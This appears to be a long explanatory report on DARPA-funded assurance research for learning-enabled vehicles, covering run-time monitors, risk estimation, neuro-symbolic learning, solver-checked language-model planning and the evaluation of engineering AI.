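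The underwater vehicle's thruster monitor goes further than a familiarity check. It calculates a p-value for every possible diagnosis and considers both how well the chosen one fits and how well the alternatives do. Stojcsics and colleagues tested it on missions with sharper turns than those in the training data. Their published percentages imply the following results for every 100 diagnoses:

| | Monitor accepted it | Monitor rejected it |
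|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 83 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 5 | 11 |

The monitor therefore caught about 70% of the network's mistakes. When a thruster weakened, the vehicle could rebalance the others or switch off the faulty one and its partner. Even with the missed mistakes, these corrections reduced the number of fault types for which the vehicle failed every run from eight of 20 to two.

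Monitors can also raise alarms about unfamiliar inputs that turn out to be harmless. In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a self-driving controller on roads with painted lines meant to mislead it. Their detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Checking the aircraft's position independently

Collins Aerospace reduced the problem of familiar-looking errors by measuring the position of Boeing's taxiing aircraft in several ways. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the rule that developers of aviation software must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers cannot yet show this for a trained network, so Collins surrounded the network with software to keep the aircraft safe if the network behaved unexpectedly.

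The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line, and this estimate guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the same distance without using the network. The first uses GPS measurements of velocity, the second uses conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third uses measurements of acceleration. The software normally uses GPS. It switches to the painted line if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and uses acceleration only when both other methods are unavailable.

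Another program, the contingency manager, uses the chosen estimate to decide whether the aircraft should continue normally, slow down or halt. It considers both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary halts on the runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the program that selects the monitor, with proofs that the code was correct.

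The architecture also includes a check for unfamiliar images, but Collins used it mainly to help the aircraft recover after slowing or stopping. The three position monitors can catch a wrong estimate even when the image looks familiar, because they do not depend on the network. But they are not fully independent of the camera, because the software uses the painted-line estimate to reset the GPS position.

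The team created the defect for the Phase 1 demonstration by training the network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

Cofer asked whether engineers can always design monitors and a safe fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. Taxiing is a favourable case because conventional instruments can measure the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. Collision avoidance in the air, which Collins took on in Phase 2, is harder because the monitor has to track other aircraft and an aeroplane cannot stop.

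Vanderbilt researchers tried a related approach on a one-tenth-scale car. Before carrying out a steering command from the network, the software calculated where the car could go next and switched to a slower, safer controller if the car might hit something. Karsai and colleagues report that this check eliminated the collisions that occurred without it. The calculation added an average of 7–20 milliseconds. It required an accurate model of the car's motion and the locations of obstacles, but no analysis of the network.

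### How confident is the system at this moment?

A dynamic assurance case needs an up-to-date estimate of how well its claims hold. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes such an estimate, developed at SGT, part of the engineering company KBR, for the claim that the taxiing aircraft stays within two metres of the centre line.

The assurance measure, which is the system's current confidence in the claim, comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that revises its estimates as new observations arrive. The model divides the runway's width into nine strips and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each, using the latest image, the neural network's previous estimates of position and heading, and any warning that the image is unfamiliar. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven strips within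 two metres of the line.

The model also forecasts the aircraft's position up to two seconds ahead, roughly the time it would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds and the aircraft may slow or stop. The team and its industrial partners set this threshold by engineering judgement. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous deviations but cause more unnecessary stops.

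In simulation, the team tested a network trained only in clear weather. When the aircraft was more than two metres from the line under overcast skies, the network's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time. The probability model detected 99% of these deviations, but it also rejected the claim that the aircraft was within two metres in 20% of the cases where it was.

Both the network and the probability model missed deviations even in clear weather like that of the training data. In a test at 11:45 in the morning, the network recognised 20% of the deviations and the probability model recognised 80%.

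### ReSonAte's risk estimates

While SGT's measure gives the probability that a particular claim is true, Vanderbilt's ReSonAte estimates how often accidents will happen under current conditions. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) based ReSonAte on bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might prevent it.

In their driving example, the threat is a pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow the car. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and the second barrier, radar-triggered emergency braking, should prevent a collision. For one type of threat, the calculation is:

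collision rate = threat rate × chance that the controller fails × chance that emergency braking fails

Suppose an obstacle appears once a minute, the controller fails 10% of the time and emergency braking fails 20% of the time. The estimated rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 collisions a minute. If glare raises the controller's failure rate to 50%, the estimate rises to 0.1 collisions a minute.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barriers' failure rates from simulations with different weather and camera faults. While the car is driving, ReSonAte uses the monitors' readings to update these rates and recalculate the risk. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the relevant claim in the assurance case fails. The car can then stop. In the same situation, an underwater vehicle can surface.

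Across 608 simulated runs, ReSonAte's changing estimates predicted collisions better than a single fixed rate, even though the team calculated that rate afterwards from the collisions that had occurred. The estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision a minute.

The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, partly because the researchers deliberately introduced faults and bad weather. These crashes supplied plenty of data. A car fit for public roads would crash so rarely that random simulations might contain almost no accidents to learn from, so Hartsell and colleagues propose searching for dangerous combinations of conditions instead.

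The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the current conditions are known. If an electrical fault missing from the model disabled both the camera and the radar, ReSonAte could greatly underestimate the risk.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it relied on increased the time for each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, leaving fewer than five updates a second. These figures come from an early prototype, so they do not show whether the program's later tools met the 10% overhead target.

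The team also tried ReSonAte on a simulated BlueROV2. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25 when one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle rebalanced its thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues called these results preliminary and were still checking the estimates against more runs.

### Neema's own publications

Neema is not listed as an author of any of the works described above. The list of his papers in dblp, a computer science bibliography, was updated in October 2025 and includes none on dynamic assurance cases or on OOD detection for road vehicles. It has no entries for 2020 to 2022, when much of this research appeared. Himanshu Neema, also at Vanderbilt, is a different researcher who co-wrote a paper with Sandeep Neema in 2009.

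In 2007 Sandeep Neema published a paper on a related problem, handling faults automatically in large real-time systems, with Abhishek Dubey, Gabor Karsai, Ted Bapty and others. Dubey, Karsai and Bapty later worked on the ALC toolchain.

He returned to underwater vehicles in *Hardware in the Loop Evaluation on Autonomous Underwater Vehicles using an Edge Device* (2025), written with Joseph Hite, Nagabhushan Mahadevan, Dániel Stojcsics, Karsai and four others. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers run software on a real computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to the software's commands. An edge device is a computer that processes data where it is collected, in this case on or near the vehicle.

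Such a test could show whether software developed on desktop machines runs fast enough on the smaller computers in vehicles. However, the dblp entry lists only the title, authors and page numbers, not how the team set up the test, what they measured, or whether the test included assurance monitors.

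## How did Neema's work extend to symbolic reasoning and engineering design?

Neema started two other DARPA programs while Assured Autonomy was running. Symbiotic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems, which began in 2019, used AI to help engineers design vehicles. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which he announced in 2022, aimed to produce learned components that fail less often and are easier to check. Since leaving DARPA, he has co-written papers on using formal tools to catch language models' mistakes and on testing AI systems that do engineering.

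### Designing vehicles with an AI partner

A larger battery makes a drone heavier, so the drone may need bigger motors, which drain the battery faster. Engineers work through many such loops by hand. Neema called the process "largely manual, costly, and inefficient" and said it sometimes takes decades, according to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks Proposals to Drive CPS Design With AI*. Symbiotic Design aimed to cut the time from conceiving a system to deploying it from years to months, according to *SDCPS* (2023), a synopsis from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational-testing office.

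DARPA (2019) wanted tools that could search existing designs, combine parts of them and evaluate the results. According to DARPA's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, engineers would contribute intuitive connections between fields, while the software searched far more combinations than people can. Slides in CPS-VO's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* also raise the practical problem of how to exchange ideas with engineers without overloading them.

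Vanderbilt won $8.7 million for the Design.R project, according to the university's *DARPA grant advances AI-assisted CPS design work*. The project team worked on underwater and aerial vehicles. Detailed simulations are slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict simulation results, and an optimisation program used the results so far to choose which design to try next. A team member's project page, *DARPA SDCPS*, reports that the network gave a 100-fold speedup with an average error of 1.85%, and that the work reduced drag by 46%.

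At that speed, software can assess about a hundred candidates in the time one simulation would take. But it cannot reliably rank two designs whose results differ by 1%, so engineers would still want to simulate the best candidates. The drag figure depends on the starting design, since a crude shape leaves more room for improvement. These numbers don't measure whether the program met its main goal, because developing a vehicle also includes building and testing it.

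The research institute SRI International received $5.63 million, according to its *Neuro-symbolic Co-designer for Symbiotic Design of Cyber Physical Systems (DARPA)*. Susmit Jha's group there had too little data to learn from. Jha explains in *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* that the group used AI to generate AircraftVerse, a collection of aircraft designs. Each entry has a computer model of the aircraft, a tree of its components and the results of engineering simulations. In another experiment, a learning program that designed vehicles for rugged ground abandoned square and cylindrical wheels and mostly chose spheres. An engineer would still have to judge whether anyone could build and steer such a vehicle, which is a good reason to keep a human in the partnership.

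### Why add symbolic knowledge?

Assured Autonomy's tools could find defects in a learned component, but engineers had no dependable way to repair them. Retraining the network did not guarantee that the defect would disappear. Monitors could stop the vehicle when the network failed, but a vehicle that kept stopping could not finish its mission. DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, gives both problems as reasons for the new program.

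Symbolic knowledge is knowledge that people can read and computers can reason with, such as rules, equations and maps. DARPA hypothesized that many failures occur because networks lack background knowledge and treat each input as unrelated to the others. Suppose a network detects a lorry in one camera frame and an empty road in the next. A rule that lorries do not vanish would expose the mistake, even if the second image looked ordinary.

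Rules also help with assurance. Neema had said that for learned components the data is the specification, which leaves engineers with little to check a network against. A written rule restores part of the specification, which engineers can compare with a requirement. Formal verification tools can also analyse a short program much more easily than a network with millions of parameters.

Rules alone are not enough. DARPA's example was Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge. It contains tens of millions of rules and is still inadequate for many real tasks. Hand-written rules also work poorly on noisy camera images, which neural networks handle well.

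The call for proposals sketches one way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The system first trains a neural network to fit the data, then searches for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or pieces of program, that can reproduce the same data. It tests how well the two work together and repeats both steps until the symbolic part stops changing. When in use, the system revises its answer until it fits both the neural and symbolic parts.

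DARPA offered this only as an illustration, and cited two early results as reasons for confidence. One system learned to control a vehicle with small programs that engineers could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. Another used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases its accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline.

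### What ANSR asked for

DARPA (2022) quoted Neema as saying that assurance would be "integral to trust" in autonomous systems. The program's test was a surveillance mission in a crowded city. A soldier would choose the area, and an autonomous system would then explore it, avoid collisions and work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral. The system would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can cover weapons, with a human supervising its use.

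The plan had phases of 18, 15 and 15 months and assumed a start in January 2023, so it would end around the beginning of 2027. In Phase 1, teams would test parts of the mission separately in simulation. For example, they could test movement decisions while assuming perfect perception. Phase 2 would join the parts, and Phase 3 would move to live exercises at military sites.

DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance drop of less than 5% when evaluators changed a scene, for instance by altering its contents and how things moved. The second target is a good test of the hypothesis, because a system that understands how a scene works should cope better with such changes than one that has only learned what scenes usually look like.

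Neema left DARPA about three months after the announcement, and Alvaro Velasquez was running ANSR by the time the agency named the teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

| Work | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | UCLA, University of Central Florida, SRI, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Assurance methods | SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
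| Test missions | Systems & Technology Research |
| Independent evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

All four assurance teams had also worked on Assured Autonomy or its tools. This gave them relevant experience but made the separate evaluator more important.

### What ANSR has produced so far

The program's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the drop to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the program nearing its end. Public results for the whole program, including the live exercise, are hard to find.

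SRI received $5.4 million, according to SRI International's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*. Jha's slides describe a system called TrinityAI, in which one layer recognises objects, another predicts their movements and activities, and a third reasons about them with logical rules and background knowledge. The layers check one another, and strong disagreement between them is a sign that something is wrong.

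Jha compared TrinityAI with a standard image network on partly hidden objects:

| Share of object hidden | Standard network, all objects | TrinityAI, all objects | Standard network, bicycles | TrinityAI, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 95.5% | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 93.1% | 2.4% | 31.4% |

TrinityAI's overall accuracy fell by less than three points when half of each object was hidden, but it recognised fewer than a third of the bicycles. Bicycles made up only 1% of the objects, so these errors barely affected the overall score. Jha lists ANSR among several funders of the group's research but doesn't link it to this experiment, so it is unclear how much the program contributed.

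DARPA has continued to fund the general idea. Its CLARA program combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA (2026) limited each award to $2 million and set an April 2026 deadline for proposals.

### What if the symbols are wrong?

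A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" works only if the system detects the pedestrian. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the example of a perception network that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. The system can then reason from that description without any logical error and still drive the car into the pedestrian, and a proof about the rules would not reveal the mistake.

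Training can also produce wrong symbols without anyone noticing. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and a program counts how many are a 3 or a 4. If researchers train the system only on the final count, the network could label every 3 as a 4 and the count would still be correct.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested whether symbolic programs improve assurance. They built pairs of systems that used the same image or audio network, but one system produced its final answer with another network and the other with a symbolic program. The tasks included adding handwritten digits and identifying leaves from their shape, margin and texture.

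The symbolic program helped most when the task had known arithmetic and several images to combine, because the all-neural system had trouble learning the arithmetic. It did not always help. When the symbolic systems learned shortcuts like the one with the digits, they could match the all-neural systems' accuracy but were easier for an attacker to fool. However, people could inspect the intermediate symbols and spot the shortcut, which is much harder in an all-neural system.

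Zheng and colleagues propose that when perception software identifies an object, such as a pedestrian, it should also report how certain it is, which sensors support the detection, and the conditions in which the detection remains valid. The planner could then slow the vehicle when the evidence is weak. The proposal is close to Neema's conditional evidence, applied to each statement about the scene.

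The proposal works best for doubtful detections. If the network misses the pedestrian completely, there may be no report to attach a warning to, though a separate sensor might still detect an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues accept that testing will still be needed wherever nobody can prove that the symbols match the world.

### Checking a language model's plans

Neema, Jha, Velasquez and others applied a similar division of labour to language models in 2023. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting*, outlined the method, with experiments that Jha calls preliminary. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, developed it further. A language model suggests a plan, and a solver, a program that reasons about logical constraints, decides whether the plan is valid:

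1. The user describes the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal in ordinary language. The prompt also includes two solved examples.
2. The language model translates the problem into logical constraints and proposes a plan.
3. The solver, Z3, checks whether the plan obeys the constraints and reaches the goal.
4. If the plan fails, the software adds a counterexample to the prompt. This can be the whole failed plan or just the opening moves that already rule out success.
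5. The model tries again, and the loop continues until Z3 accepts a plan.

The test problems came from blocks world, a standard planning exercise in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. In one problem, block 4 sat on block 1, which sat on block 6. Any plan that begins by lifting block 1 fails because block 4 is in the way. Returning only that first move to the model rules out every plan that starts with it, which gives the model more information than a list of twenty moves marked "wrong".

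Jha and colleagues tried GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and four older OpenAI models on problems of different sizes, and report that the models took a few rounds with the solver to reach a correct plan. The approach makes sense because checking one plan is much faster than searching for a valid one. However, the solver guarantees only that an accepted plan meets the constraints, not that the model will ever find one.

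Another weakness is that the language model writes the constraints as well as the plan, so it could misunderstand the problem and correctly solve the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues warn that a formal specification can be consistent without capturing what the user wanted. This kind of error is easy to notice in a problem with six blocks but much harder to notice in a set of traffic laws.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems and of properties of widely used software. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but a proof still covers only the property that someone wrote down.

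### Testing an AI engineer

Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) return to the idea of an AI design partner in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper lists Neema's affiliation as P-1 AI, a company in San Francisco. It defines engineering artificial general intelligence as AI that can handle a broad range of problems in designing physical systems and their controllers. The definition excludes software engineering and allows the AI to call existing simulators, as a human engineer would.

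The paper proposes six levels of ability based on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to rank learning tasks from recalling facts to making judgements. It illustrates them mostly with a delivery drone:

| Level | Example task |
|---|---|
| 1. Remember | Give the equation for a propeller's thrust |
| 2. Understand | Identify the propeller's dimensions in a design |
| 3. Apply | Calculate the effect of a larger propeller |
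| 4. Analyze | Explain why the drone cannot lift its load |
| 5. Create | Design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for 12 minutes |
| 6. Reflect | Explain which assumptions made a design fail in flight tests |

The Level 4 question concerns a 12 kg drone with four 18-inch propellers turning at 7,500 revolutions per minute. Each propeller must support a quarter of the weight:

12 × 9.81 / 4 = 29.4 newtons

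According to the model answer, each propeller produces only 26.4 newtons, so the drone stays on the ground. Thrust comes from the Level 1 equation:

T = C × ρ × n² × D⁴

Here ρ is the air density, n the number of turns per second, D the propeller's diameter and C a coefficient that depends on the propeller's shape. For this drone, T is about 836 × C newtons, so the model answer implies that C is about 0.032. But the design description does not give C. An AI that assumed 0.04 would get about 33 newtons and conclude that the drone could take off. A fair marker would therefore have to check the assumption as well as the answer.

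Neema and colleagues suggest marking answers at Levels 1–3 automatically and using simulations to check designs and repairs at Levels 4 and 5. Level 6 often needs human experts. They say language models might help with the marking, but nobody has yet shown that this works for engineering. The paper offers a way to build tests, with sample questions and answers, but does not measure how well current AI systems do on them.

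One Level 6 example is very close to Neema's earlier work. A drone climbs badly at high altitude because its designers relied on propeller data that is correct only in the denser air at sea level. An AI that could notice such conditions while designing a vehicle would help engineers list the conditions that run-time monitors need to check.

### The research agenda in October 2026

Zheng and colleagues propose future directions for neuro-symbolic assurance. Neema is not among the 14 authors, but Vanderbilt's Taylor Johnson is. The group does not expect anyone to verify a large general-purpose model soon. They argue that vehicles can be made safe without this, because the model can be used to suggest plans, tests and specifications as long as separate tools check them and a simpler, verified controller can take over.

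In the near term, researchers would use AI for tasks where a tool can check the result. One existing system, TARGET, uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language. Software checks the translation against that language's rules and turns it into driving scenarios for a simulator. Researchers would next learn to combine evidence about separate components into claims about a whole vehicle, then to certify vehicles whose assurance cases keep changing in service. Direct verification of larger models would come last.

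Much of this is still a plan. Zheng and colleagues list basic problems that have no general solution, including how to carry uncertainty from a camera to a steering decision and how to tell which evidence still applies after a developer replaces a model. Extending competitions such as VNN-COMP to cover the connections between networks, symbols and physical machines also remains a research goal.
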